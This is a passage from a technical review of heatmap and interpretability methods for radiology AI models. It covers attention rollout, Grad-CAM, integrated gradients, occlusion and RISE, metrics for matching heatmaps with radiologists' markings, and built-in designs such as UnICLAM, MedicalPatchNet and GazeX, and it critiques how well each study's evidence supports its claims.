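A hypothetical model has two layers and two patches, one at the base of the lung and one at the shoulder. After the first layer, the shoulder patch's vector is 60% shoulder and 40% lung base, while the lung-base patch's vector is unchanged. In the second layer, the answer's position takes 40% from the shoulder patch, 10% from the lung-base patch and 50% from itself. Raw attention makes the shoulder four times as important as the lung base. Rollout ranks the lung base slightly higher, giving it 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.26 and the shoulder 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.

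Rollout is still a rough estimate. It ignores the parts of each layer that transform vectors after mixing them, and it counts all attention to a patch as support for the answer, even when the patch made "yes" less likely. A rollout that covers only the language model's layers also leaves out the mixing inside the image encoder.

### Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the answer's score would change if one number in the computation changed slightly. Unlike attention weights, gradients depend on which answer the map is for.

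Grad-CAM, the most common gradient method in medical imaging, works on a late layer of the image encoder. Each feature $k$ in that layer has a value $A^k_{ij}$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid. In a transformer, this is the $k$-th number in the vector of the patch at that place. Let $y^c$ be the score of answer $c$ before the model converts scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM first gives each feature a weight, which is the gradient of the score averaged over all $Z$ places on the grid:

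$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted features at each place and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose one feature responds to fluid and has a weight of 0.5 for "yes", and another responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.3. At the base of the lung their values are 4 and 0, so the heat is 2.0. In the upper lung they are 1 and 5, which gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, and Grad-CAM sets this to zero. The clear upper lung therefore looks the same on the map as the black border around the X-ray. The map shows where the image contains features that tend to raise the score, but it leaves out evidence against the answer.

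Grad-CAM is also coarse. On a 14-by-14 grid, one cell is nearly 3 centimetres wide on a chest X-ray, about six times the width of a 5-millimetre nodule. The smooth blobs in published figures come from enlarging the grid.

Integrated gradients works on individual pixels. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, and fades in the real image $x$ step by step. At each step it computes the gradient of the score for every pixel. The heat of pixel $i$ is the average of these gradients multiplied by how much the pixel changed:

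$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

The fading lets integrated gradients credit pixels that plain gradients miss. For example, the score might rise with a slope of 1 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stay flat. If the pixel's real value is 1, the gradient there is zero, so a plain gradient map would leave the pixel dark even though it raised the score. Integrated gradients averages the slope of 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and gives the pixel 0.5. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the score for the real image and the score for the baseline.

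The heatmap depends heavily on the baseline. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so with a black baseline the pixels of a pneumothorax hardly change as the image fades in. They therefore get almost no heat, even if the model's answer depends on them. The maps are also speckled because neighbouring pixels can get very different values.

### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time, runs the model again with the same question and records how far the score of "yes" falls. Squares that cause a large fall are hot on the map. On a 320-pixel image, a 40-pixel square that moves by its own width has 64 positions. Because the map measures the effect of removing each square on its own, it can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. If a patient has fluid on both sides, covering either effusion leaves the other visible, so the score may not fall and both sides may stay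 dark.

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides many places at once. It makes thousands of random masks, each of which leaves a given place visible with probability $p$, and runs the model on every masked image. The heat at place $\lambda$ is the average score over the masks that left it visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{Np} \sum_{n=1}^{N} y^c(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

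Here $M_n$ is the $n$-th mask, with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden, and $x \odot M_n$ is the masked image. In the patient with two effusions, suppose the score is 1 whenever at least one effusion is visible and 0 otherwise, and that $p$ is one half. Masks that show the left effusion then average 1, as do masks that show the right one, while masks that show an unrelated place average 0.75. Both effusions stand out, but the contrast is modest, and random noise would hide it if there were too few masks.

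A weakness of both occlusion and RISE is that the model's score may fall just because the image looks strange, since a chest X-ray with grey or black squares on it resembles nothing in the training data. Their masks are fixed or random, whereas some models learn masks during training.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Runs for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the answer token | Attention weights of one layer | 1 |
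| Attention rollout | Attention weights of all layers | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Features and gradients of one layer | 1, plus one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients for every pixel | Dozens to hundreds, each with a backward pass |
| Occlusion with 64 squares | The answer's score | 65 |
| RISE | The answer's score | Thousands |

People without access to a model's internals can use occlusion and RISE on commercial models that return probabilities. None of these heatmaps shows how the question affected the answer. If the model answers "yes" mainly because of how the doctor worded the question, the heatmap will still mark some part of the image.

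### Heatmaps in radiology question answering

In *A Question-Centric Model for Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging*, Vu, Löfstedt and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to a model that gives extra weight to the question. Its attention module computes four attention maps, called glimpses. In two radiology examples where the question was which organ system the scan showed, the full model's heatmaps had four separate hot regions, while those from a version without the attention module had one. Vu and colleagues suggest that the extra regions may explain why the full model was more accurate. But the number of regions matches the number of glimpses, so the pattern may be due more to the model's design than to the anatomy.

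Vu and colleagues also noticed that a map could mark the right place when the model's answer was wrong. In their clearest case, an everyday photograph, the map covered a fire hydrant but the model got its colour wrong. The same happened with an image of surgical tools. They had no comparable radiology example. Their model would also have been a poor test of lesion maps, because on VQA-Med, a set of 4,200 radiology images, it correctly answered only 6.8% of questions about abnormalities, compared with 84.3% of those about the type of scan.

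Sharma, Purushotham and Reddy (2021) presented attention maps as evidence that their model, MedFuseNet, was interpretable. They compared its maps with those of two older models on four scans, of an ankle, a knee, a skull and a spine, and judged them all by eye. They did not hold the models to the same standard. They said an older model's spread-out map of the knee showed a failure to focus, but treated MedFuseNet's map, which they also described as distributed, as a success because it covered the cartilage and the shin bone. No radiologist had marked the relevant regions in advance, so there was nothing to score the maps against. It is also unclear which region would be relevant to a question about the type of scan or the organ.

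Another of their examples is more informative because the answer has a location that a reader can check. As the model generated "salter-harris fracture", a break through the growth plate near the end of a bone, its attention returned to the joint several times. However, this is a single case that the developers chose.

By 2025, small teams could build interactive attention-map tools for language-model systems. In *Adapting Lightweight Vision Language Models for Radiological Visual Question Answering* (Shourya, Dumontier and Sun, 2025), the user clicks on a word in the answer to get a raw attention map and a rollout map for it. The user can also pick an image patch and see which words of the answer are linked to it. The team selected the word "narrowing" for an X-ray of a stomach after surgery. They found that rollout highlighted broader structures, such as the passage of the digestive tract,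 more than raw attention did.

Shourya and colleagues built the tool for expert reviewers but had no clinician to try it. They checked the maps themselves, asking only broad questions such as whether a map highlighted the right organ, and skipped cases they could not judge, such as one of a patient with leukaemia. They also write that saliency is not the same as explainability. The underlying 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 39 of 50 questions about bones and joints but only 15 of 50 about the chest, so many of its chest maps accompany wrong answers.

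Mall and colleagues describe an explanation engine for Harrison.ai's model Harrison.Rad 1.5 that produces several heatmaps for each answer: Grad-CAM for the whole answer, a gradient map for any single word, attention rollout, a direct readout of attention from text to image, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the answer's score backwards through the model and divides it among the image regions. They argue that attention and gradients fail in different ways, so a region marked by several maps deserves more trust. This is sensible, although methods that use the same internal signals can also share errors. The engine leaves out regions that contain no image, and its Grad-CAM maps mark different places for a question about rib fractures than for one about a pneumothorax.

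Mall and colleagues call the engine exploratory and not yet validated, but unlike the earlier teams, they measured how often the maps matched reference boxes.

### Measuring the match

Most measures of localisation agreement first turn the heatmap into a region by keeping only the pixels above some threshold. Call this region $H$ and the radiologist's region $M$, and let vertical bars stand for area. Then

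$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the marking. Recall is the share of the marking that the map covers. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the map and the marking divided by the total area they cover together, so both missed and extra area lower it.

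Two other measures need no threshold. The pointing game checks whether the hottest pixel lies inside the marking, and the hit rate is the share of images where it does. The share of heat inside the mask is the total heat within the marking divided by the total heat in the image.

For example, an image might consist of 100 equal squares, 10 of which contain a lesion. The first heatmap colours all 100 squares equally. The second colours 10 squares, 4 of them in the lesion, and makes those 4 three times as hot as the other 6. The third colours only 2 squares, both in the lesion.

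| Map | Precision | Recall | IoU | Pointing game | Share of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 squares | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% chance of a hit | 10% |
| 10 squares, 4 in the lesion | 40% | 40% | 25% | Hit | 67% |
| 2 squares, both in the lesion | 100% | 20% | 20% | Hit | 100% |

The map that covers everything has perfect recall but is useless for locating the lesion. The smallest map would direct a doctor straight to the lesion, yet it has a lower IoU than the map with six squares in the wrong place. Someone who compares the maps by a single number can therefore choose the wrong one, and developers can raise most of these numbers by adjusting the threshold.

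Hit rates also depend on the size of the marking. A random point would hit the lesion in this image 10% of the time, but an enlarged heart that fills a quarter of the X-ray 25% of the time. Hit rates for different findings are hard to compare without knowing how often a random point would hit each one.

### Seven methods against radiologists

The most thorough comparison of heatmaps with radiologists' markings predates today's VLMs and concerns image classifiers, which take no question and score a fixed list of findings. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks on CheXpert, a large public set of chest X-rays, using only whole-image labels. They then applied seven heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, its relatives Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation, and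 DeepLIFT, which also passes the score backwards through the network.

Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings independently and marked the most representative point of each. This second group provided a human benchmark, because radiologists don't draw identical outlines. The two groups agreed best on enlarged hearts, but even there the average IoU between their outlines was 0.720.

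Saporta and colleagues compared the human benchmark with Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet121, because that combination matched the outlines best overall. Its IoU was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. By IoU it was clearly worse on five of the ten findings and clearly better on two, consolidation and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). By hit rate it was worse on seven and better on none. The better IoU on two findings may therefore reflect how differently radiologists outline hazy areas more than the quality of the heatmaps.

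The largest gap was for lung lesions, where the heatmaps' IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and their hit rate 65.9% lower. Across findings, the heatmaps matched worse when the abnormality was small, long and thin, or irregularly shaped. When a finding appeared in several places, the heatmaps often merged them into one large area, and their hit rate fell further below the radiologists'. Saporta and colleagues suspect the cause is the coarse 14-by-14 grid, which they had to enlarge to fit X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. This would explain why Grad-CAM fails on small lesions, but not why it still outperformed methods that work on single pixels. The pixel maps were so speckled that the team had to blur them before measuring IoU.

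The classifier's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of its heatmaps. It detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well (AUROC 0.969), but the hottest pixel fell on the device only 35.7% of the time, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 90%. The heatmap method may have failed rather than the classifier, because a coarse grid does not easily cover a long, thin catheter.

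Heatmaps tended to match radiologists' markings better when the model predicted a higher probability, but the correlation was weak across all findings (a rank correlation of 0.285, where 1 is perfect). Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the model is confident that a finding is present, but they did not test this with clinicians.

The headline figures also somewhat overstate the match. They cover only cases in which the finding was present and the model detected it. When a model reports an effusion that isn't there, there is no outline to compare the map with, and these are the cases in which a doctor most needs a warning. The maps were also averaged over many saved versions of the network, and maps from the best single version had a lower IoU for all ten findings.

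Saporta and colleagues publicly released some of their expert outlines as CheXlocalize, a set of 885 outlines on 234 X-rays. They recommend reporting IoU and hit rate together. In one of their examples, a heatmap for a pleural effusion had an IoU of 0.078, but its hottest point was inside the effusion.

### Results from newer models

Heatmaps from more recent encoders match radiologists' boxes better, but far from perfectly. Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, trained an encoder called RayDINO on 840,000 chest X-rays without labels or reports. Part of the training was filling in hidden pieces of the image, which encourages the encoder to keep local detail. For each finding, they added a small classifier that combines the patch vectors using attention weights, and used those weights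 as the heatmap.

Moutakanni and colleagues tested RayDINO's heatmaps on VinDr, a Vietnamese dataset with boxes drawn by radiologists. Averaged over the findings, the hottest area was inside the box 52.7% of the time, compared with 42.5% for UniChest, the best competing model. The researchers write that the maps pinpoint disease accurately, which is hard to reconcile with a miss in nearly half of cases. The 52.7% figure also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 44.8% to 59.8%.

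UniChest detected the findings on the same dataset slightly better than RayDINO, with an AUROC of 0.928 compared with 0.915. It had an advantage because its training data included VinDr images. Its heatmaps were still worse than RayDINO's, as one would expect if detecting findings and locating them are partly separate abilities. The hit rates cannot be compared directly with those from CheXlocalize, because the findings differ and boxes are larger than outlines. RayDINO's classifiers also do not answer questions.

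Harrison.Rad 1.5 does answer questions. Mall and colleagues counted a hit when the region the model attended to fell within the reference box.

| Test images | Correct answers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| FracAtlas (fractures) | 90.2% | 78.7% |
| MS-CXR (chest X-rays) | 61.2% | 90.2% |

They prefer hit rate to IoU because a model can attend to the correct area without tracing the edge of the lesion. This is a fair criticism of IoU, but using hit rate makes a baseline more important. Chest findings cluster in a few places, so a map with a fixed bright spot over the lower lungs would hit many boxes without any model. The 90.2% hit rate is impressive only to the extent that it exceeds that map's score.

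On the chest X-rays, 38.8% of the answers were wrong but only 9.8% of the maps missed the box, so in at least 29% of cases the map hit the box and the answer was wrong. Mall and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the image, and they compare it to a radiologist who looks at the right spot but draws the wrong conclusion. The numbers would be the same, however, if the maps followed the anatomy mentioned in the question, regardless of what the model had detected there.

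For fractures, the maps missed in 21.3% of cases but only 9.8% of the answers were wrong, so in at least 11.5% of cases the model answered correctly although the map missed the fracture. Mall and colleagues compare the misses to search errors, in which a radiologist never looks at the relevant area, but a radiologist who made such an error would usually fail to report the fracture. Where the model answered correctly despite a miss, either the map did not accurately show what the model used, or the model based its answer on something other than the fracture.

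### What a good match leaves open

A heatmap can mark the right place while the model uses something else, such as the chest drain in the invented pneumothorax case. This is especially easy to miss when a finding's position varies little. Saporta and colleagues point out that effusions and enlarged hearts appear in much the same place on every frontal X-ray, while lesions can be anywhere. A method that always highlighted the bases of the lungs would score well on effusions. This is a realistic concern, since GLoRIA's maps hardly moved when McInerney and colleagues replaced the text with a random sentence. High agreement on lung nodules would be stronger evidence because their position varies.

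A model can also use a valid sign outside the marked region, because the markings show where the abnormality is and the evidence for it may extend further. For example, radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the chest's. A model that did the same would need the inner edges of the ribs, which lie outside any outline of the heart, and its heatmap would score lower for highlighting them. A collapsed lung can also pull the windpipe to one side, and a box around the lung would exclude this sign.

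The measurements exclude correct "no" answers because there is nothing to mark. But radiologists also use what is absent from an image. Saporta and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, which doctors recognise partly by the lack of normal lung texture near the edge of the chest. They suggest that explanations showing how the image would have to differ for the answer to change might suit such cases better than heatmaps.

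Low agreement is just as ambiguous. The model may rely on something irrelevant, and the heatmap correctly shows this. Or the model may use the right evidence and the heatmap method fails to show it, or both the model and the method may be at fault. Saporta and colleagues stress that the overlap score is the same in all these situations, and they conclude that nobody should use heatmaps to judge where a model finds its evidence. They worry most that a hospital might reject a sound model because of a poor heatmap.

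## Interpretability built into the architecture

In ante-hoc interpretability, researchers design a model that needs no separate heatmap method, so they do not have to guess whether the model or the heatmap method is at fault. Post-hoc methods, such as the explanation engine of Mall and colleagues, explain a finished model.

Developers use "ante-hoc" for at least three different designs:

- The map is part of the computation. The model calculates its answer from the map, so a different map can produce a different answer.
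- The training encourages meaningful regions. An extra task pushes the model to pick out parts of the image, such as organs, but the answer does not have to depend on them.
- The model learns to look where experts look. Developers record radiologists' eye movements and train the model to reproduce them.

A map is certain to affect the answer only if the model computes the answer from it. Training on meaningful regions or on eye movements may still help, but the resulting maps need the same tests as any post-hoc heatmap.

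### UnICLAM's two encoders

In *UnICLAM*, Zhan, Peng and colleagues (2022) present their radiology VQA model as ante-hoc interpretable. In their 2023 revision, they define this as building interpretability into the training process, which is a looser standard than making the answer depend on the map.

UnICLAM is a dual-stream model. Its image and text encoders are both transformers with 12 layers, and the team pre-trained them on ROCO, the captioned journal images behind PubMedCLIP. To make the two encoders work in similar ways, the team added a penalty on the distance between their parameters:

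$$L_{gs} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left(e^{\frac{K-k}{K}} - 1\right) \lVert \theta_k^V - \theta_k^T \rVert^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of layers, and $\theta_k^V$ and $\theta_k^T$ are the parameters of layer $k$ in the image and text encoders. With 12 layers, the weight on the distance falls from about 1.50 at layer 1 to 0.65 at layer 6, 0.09 at layer 11 and zero at layer 12. The penalty therefore keeps the early layers of the two encoders similar while letting the later ones specialise.

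Going by the published equations, the parameter penalty is the only link between UnICLAM's encoders during pre-training. ConVIRT's contrastive loss compares each image with its report. UnICLAM's compares a partly hidden image with the full image and with other images, and does the same with captions, but no term compares an image with its own caption. Two encoders can have similar parameters without placing a picture of an effusion near the word "effusion", so most of that connection has to come from fine-tuning on questions, when a further network combines the two outputs.

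### The masking game

UnICLAM's explanations are its masks, which come from a technique called adversarial masking. Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, developed it on everyday photographs. Many image encoders learn by coping with images that have random pieces missing. Shi and colleagues argued that this is too easy, since a network can often guess a missing piece of a bird's wing from the pixels around it. They trained a second network to choose what to hide:

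1. The masking network divides the image among $N$ masks. UnICLAM uses four for the image and, with a similar network, two for the text.
2. The encoder produces one vector for the complete image and one for each masked version.
3. The loss $\mathcal{L}_j$ for mask $j$ is low when the masked version's vector is close to that of the complete image and far from those of other images. Training adjusts the encoder $E$ to lower the loss and the masking network $M$ to raise it.

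$$\min_E \max_M \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_j(x; E, M)$$

Hiding scattered pixels does little to hinder the encoder, which can infer them from neighbouring pixels. Hiding the whole heart does more damage, so the masks tend to cover whole structures. Hiding the entire image would also defeat the encoder, so Shi and colleagues prevent this with a penalty of $1/\sin(\pi a)$, where $a$ is the share of the image that a mask covers. The penalty is 1 for a mask covering half the image, 3.2 for one covering 10% and 32 for one covering 1%. UnICLAM's published objective does not include this penalty.

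On photographs, the masks often covered an animal, part of an animal or the background. However, *Improving self-supervised representation learning via sequential adversarial masking* (2022), which extends the method, describes masks that cross the edges of objects or contain stray pixels.

Small lesions are poor candidates for a mask, because hiding a 5-millimetre nodule would probably change the vector for a whole chest X-ray very little, and Shi and colleagues' penalty would exceed 2,000 for a mask of that size. A chest drain is a better candidate. Shi and colleagues expect the masks to target informative features, including any spurious correlations in the data.

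The encoder is trained to produce the same vector whether or not the masked part of the image is visible, so as it improves, its output depends less on that part. A mask marks something that was hard for the encoder to do without during training, but the finished encoder may have learned to infer it from the rest of the image.

### What the masks did for accuracy

UnICLAM scored 73.2% on VQA-RAD and 83.1% on SLAKE, ahead of the 11 earlier methods in Zhan and colleagues' comparison. PubMedCLIP, which they retrained, reached 71.1% and 80.1%. Newer models such as AMiF have since overtaken it. The team also tested simpler versions on VQA-RAD:

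| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identical parameters in both encoders, random masks | 70.1% |
| Parameter penalty, random masks | 71.4% |
| Parameter penalty, adversarial masks, encoders trained separately | 72.7% |
| Parameter penalty, adversarial masks, encoders trained together | 73.2% |

Replacing random masks with adversarial ones raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about eight of the 451 test questions. The standard deviation between runs was about one point. This is reasonable evidence that hiding whole structures during training helps, but a training method can improve a model without explaining any of its answers. The comparison also lacks a version with two fully independent encoders, so it shows that similar parameters worked better than identical ones, but not whether the encoders needed to share anything.

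Zhan and colleagues then tried the model on heart failure, using 97 chest X-rays and 800 chest CT images from patients with and without the condition. For each image they asked whether the heart's shadow was abnormally large and whether the shadows of the lung vessels were thickened. Two "yes" answers counted as a diagnosis of heart failure. After training the model on VQA-RAD, they trained it further on just 5 X-rays and 10 CT images and tested it on the rest. It scored 95.9% on X-rays and 92.4% on CT, compared with 89.9% and 85.5% for PubMedCLIP.

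The scores are striking for so little training data, but the test was small and loosely controlled. With only 92 test X-rays, a single answer changes the score on a question by more than a percentage point. Zhan and colleagues do not give the number of patients, and the CT images show different levels of the chest, so slices from one patient could have ended up in both training and testing. The images without heart failure all date from October and November 2022, while those with it go back to April 2021. A change in how the hospital took or processed its scans could have helped the model tell the two groups apart.

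### From a meaningful mask to an explanation

Zhan and colleagues support their claim that UnICLAM is interpretable with six example images they selected and a time measurement. One example pairs a chest X-ray with a question about where the aortic arch is. An orange mask outlines the arch, green and yellow masks cover the lungs, and the text mask highlights "where" and "aortic arch". An older model's attention map covers the windpipe and some of the black background. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the masks locate the relevant anatomy more precisely and that the image and text masks correspond. Producing an image mask took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.08 for a Grad-CAM map. They report no radiologist ratings or overlap scores, although they could have measured overlap using SLAKE's organ outlines.

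Suppose the orange mask follows the aortic arch perfectly. For it to explain the answer, more would have to be true:

1. Hiding the arch changes the encoder's vector. The masking network looks for structures with this effect, but the encoder learns to make the effect small.
2. The change affects the answer. Fine-tuning alters the encoder and adds a fusion network and a classifier, any of which could disregard the arch.
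3. The mask belongs to this question. A question about the lungs should produce a different one.

The published equations are evidence against the last condition. They compute the image mask from the image alone, so the mask is the same for every question. Someone who asks about the aortic arch and then about the lungs in the same image would get the same four coloured regions both times. The orange region looks like the explanation for the aortic arch question because the reader knows the question and picks the colour that fits. By the same reasoning, the text mask for a given question is the same for every patient.

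The second condition has no support either. The formula for the answer gives the classifier the combined outputs of the two encoders and does not include the masks, so a developer could delete the masking networks after pre-training without changing any answers. Zhan and colleagues say the masks are fast because the model generates them before the encoder runs. That order also means a mask cannot reflect anything the encoder, the fusion network or the classifier did with the image.

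UnICLAM's masks may therefore be useful as rough outlines of anatomy, but they are weaker explanations than Grad-CAM maps, which at least depend on the answer's score.

Newer work applies region training closer to where a model produces its answer. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a training loss that improves logit lens maps in models that generate text. These maps compare the vector of each image patch with the model's vocabulary to show where in the image a word such as "effusion" fits best. Because the language model uses the same patch vectors, the maps are more closely connected to the answer than UnICLAM's masks are, although the language model can still give the highlighted patches little weight.

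### A map that is part of the decision

MedicalPatchNet, which Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, developed for chest X-rays, computes its decision directly from its map. It is a classifier for a fixed list of 14 labels and takes no question. The model cuts an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 squares, each about 5 centimetres wide on a typical chest X-ray. The same network processes every square separately and gives it a score $z_i$ for each label. The model averages the scores and converts the result into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

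$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{64} \sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i\right)$$

The map shows the 64 scores, with red for evidence supporting a finding and blue for evidence against it. If four squares at the base of the lung score 20 each for pleural effusion and the other 60 score −0.5 each, the average is (80 − 30)/64, or 0.78, which gives a probability of 69%. If the four squares had scored zero, the average would be −0.47 and the probability 38%. A reader can work out the effect of any square from the map without running the model again.

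In the invented pneumothorax case, a heatmap highlighted the top of the lung while the model relied on the drain. MedicalPatchNet could not produce that mismatch, because the drain can raise the probability only by raising the scores of the squares that contain it. Wienholt and colleagues show a real X-ray that their model wrongly classified as a pneumothorax, on which the map traces a chest tube. Grad-CAM and two related methods, applied to an ordinary network, also highlighted the tube, but less clearly.

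To measure how much performance this design loses, the team trained the same type of network on whole images from the same 223,414 X-rays. On the ten findings with expert outlines, the AUROC was 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the ordinary network. On all 14 labels, it was 0.902 against 0.911, and MedicalPatchNet's average sensitivity was 3.5 points lower. Performance dropped most on pneumonia, where larger squares helped.

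Wienholt and colleagues also compared hit rates on the CheXlocalize test images. The MedicalPatchNet figures below are for the unscaled scores.

| Finding | MedicalPatchNet | Grad-CAM on the ordinary network | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 79.4% | 19.5% | 100% |
| Support devices | 66.8% | 27.2% | 93.3% |
| Lung lesion | 56.4% | 21.6% | 85.0% |
| Pleural effusion | 37.2% | 30.8% | 71.8% |
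| Enlarged heart | 26.9% | 37.6% | 97.2% |
| Average of all ten findings | 48.5% | 37.6% | 81.4% |

The higher average comes from the first four findings in the table, and Grad-CAM did better on the other six. Wienholt and colleagues report that MedicalPatchNet did better on nine of the ten, but for each finding they count the better of two versions of its map, one of which multiplies the scores by the predicted probability. For pneumothorax, the 95% confidence interval is 50% to 100%. On correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM++ had a higher IoU (0.238) than the better MedicalPatchNet version (0.168).

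These comparisons matter less than they seem to, because a faithful map can score worse than a random one. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a model that detects fractures using only the side marker on the X-ray. A map that correctly highlights the marker would miss every fracture, while one that highlights bones at random would sometimes hit one.

MedicalPatchNet guarantees only that its map shows each square's exact contribution to the decision. A 5-centimetre square can contain ribs, vessels and part of a tube, and the map does not show which of them raised the score. A bias that affects the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one manufacturer's scanners, would change all the squares alike and leave no visible spot on the map. The model also cannot combine distant signs, such as an enlarged heart and hazy areas in both lungs, which together suggest congestion. The smoother published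 maps average the scores over several shifted copies of the image, so only the coarse grid shows the scores that were added up for one decision.

Another design, B-cos, gives finer maps and lets patches exchange information. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023), the whole network amounts to a weighted sum of the input values for any given image, so the pixels' contributions summarise the complete model. The weights depend on the image, so hiding one patch can change the contributions of all the others. A reader therefore could not do the subtraction by hand, as they could in the effusion example. *B-cosification* (2024) converts CLIP to this design and explains the similarity score between an image and a text. This is a step towards explanations that depend on wording, but the score is not an answer to a question, and the localisation tests used everyday photographs.

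### Learning from radiologists' eye movements

In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM called GazeX to look at chest X-rays as radiologists do. GazeX has 2 billion parameters and builds on the general model Qwen2-VL. The eye-tracking data come from REFLACX, a set of 3,032 recordings in which five radiologists dictated their findings while a camera followed their gaze. For each finding, the team took the gaze points from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned it, clustered them, and recorded each cluster's centre and bounding box.

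GazeX learned to predict the clusters for a written finding, follow them in the order the radiologist looked, and restore that order after the team had shuffled it. Its predicted positions agreed moderately with the radiologists', with intraclass correlations of 0.62 horizontally and 0.65 vertically, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen2-VL did worse, even after the team had trained it on boxes from the same gaze data. On a simpler correlation measure, it scored 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically, while GazeX scored 0.63 in both directions.

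The team also turned the clusters into smooth maps and compared them. GazeX's maps had a similarity of 0.89 to those of two of the radiologists, and the radiologists' maps had an average similarity above 0.90 to one another. But radiologists spend most of their time looking at the lungs and heart, so a fixed map centred on the chest might also score quite well.

GazeX correctly answered 65.1% of a large set of chest X-ray questions, the best overall result among the models Lee and colleagues compared. It scored 90.2% on questions about whether a finding was present and 59.4% on questions about which abnormality the image showed. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any phrase in it matched any phrase in the reference.

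GazeX's gaze maps predict where a radiologist would look. The model generates them as an additional output, and nothing in its design makes the answer depend on them. It could learn that radiologists look at the lung bases when they mention an effusion, and predict those positions from the word alone. In one test, Lee and colleagues gave GazeX the radiologists' own findings as text, and its predicted positions matched the radiologists' about as well as when it had to produce the findings itself. Nodules would again be a better test, because the word alone doesn't indicate where they are.

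The accuracy gains do not show that the model has learned to use the right regions either. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied methods that train a model to rely on the regions people look at in everyday photographs. They used a test set on which models that guess common answers score poorly. One method raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% when trained with real human attention maps, but it also reached 48.0% with irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random ones. The training apparently helped by making the model less likely to guess from the question alone. Even with the real maps, the model relied most on one of the three most relevant regions for only about 30% of its correct answers.

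Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found something similar with medical images. They used masks drawn by experts to train classifiers to ignore everything outside the relevant area. This improved performance on data that differed from the training set, but the classifiers whose heatmaps best matched the masks did not reliably perform best on such data. Lee and colleagues removed each of GazeX's three training tasks in turn, and performance fell every time. They did not test a model trained on gaze recorded from another patient's image, which would show whether the gaze locations themselves mattered.

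*Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses gaze, but only during pre-training, to align the radiologist's spoken words with the image patches the radiologist was looking at. The model needs no gaze data for later tasks such as writing reports.

GazeX's predictions may be more useful as a checklist than as an explanation. A map of where experts usually look could remind a radiologist to check the lung behind the heart, whether or not the model used that region. Lee and colleagues have not yet tested this with readers, and they say the effects on missed findings, false alarms and reporting time still need prospective studies.

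### What open questions would require

MedicalPatchNet's design could extend fairly directly to a VQA model that chooses its answer from a list. The model would score every possible answer for each square of the image, using only that square and the question, and choose the answer with the highest average score. Each answer would have its own map, and the maps would change with the question, unlike UnICLAM's masks.

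The wording of the question could still determine the answer. If the model had learned that the answer to "Is there an effusion?" is usually "yes", every square could add a little to the score for "yes". The map would then have an even tint that is easy to miss, like the effect of a scanner's contrast. Developers could run the same question with a blank image and show the score next to the map.

*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a way to compute the answer to a location question from a map, without retraining the model. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, gives each strip separately to an ordinary VLM, and asks whether it contains the object. The value of each cell in the map is the "yes" probability of its row multiplied by that of its column. The method then subtracts the lowest value in the map from every cell and uses the results as weights to average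 the cell centres, which gives the location. This takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid.

The wording is the same for every strip, so the location has to come from the image. But if the wording raises the probability for all the strips, it can turn a "no" into a "yes" while leaving the location roughly unchanged. Multiplying rows by columns also creates false spots. With one nodule at the top left of the image and another at the bottom right, two rows and two columns have high values, so the map also marks the top right and bottom left. The tests of *AnswerMap* used everyday images, and when the answer is in words, the map only accompanies it.

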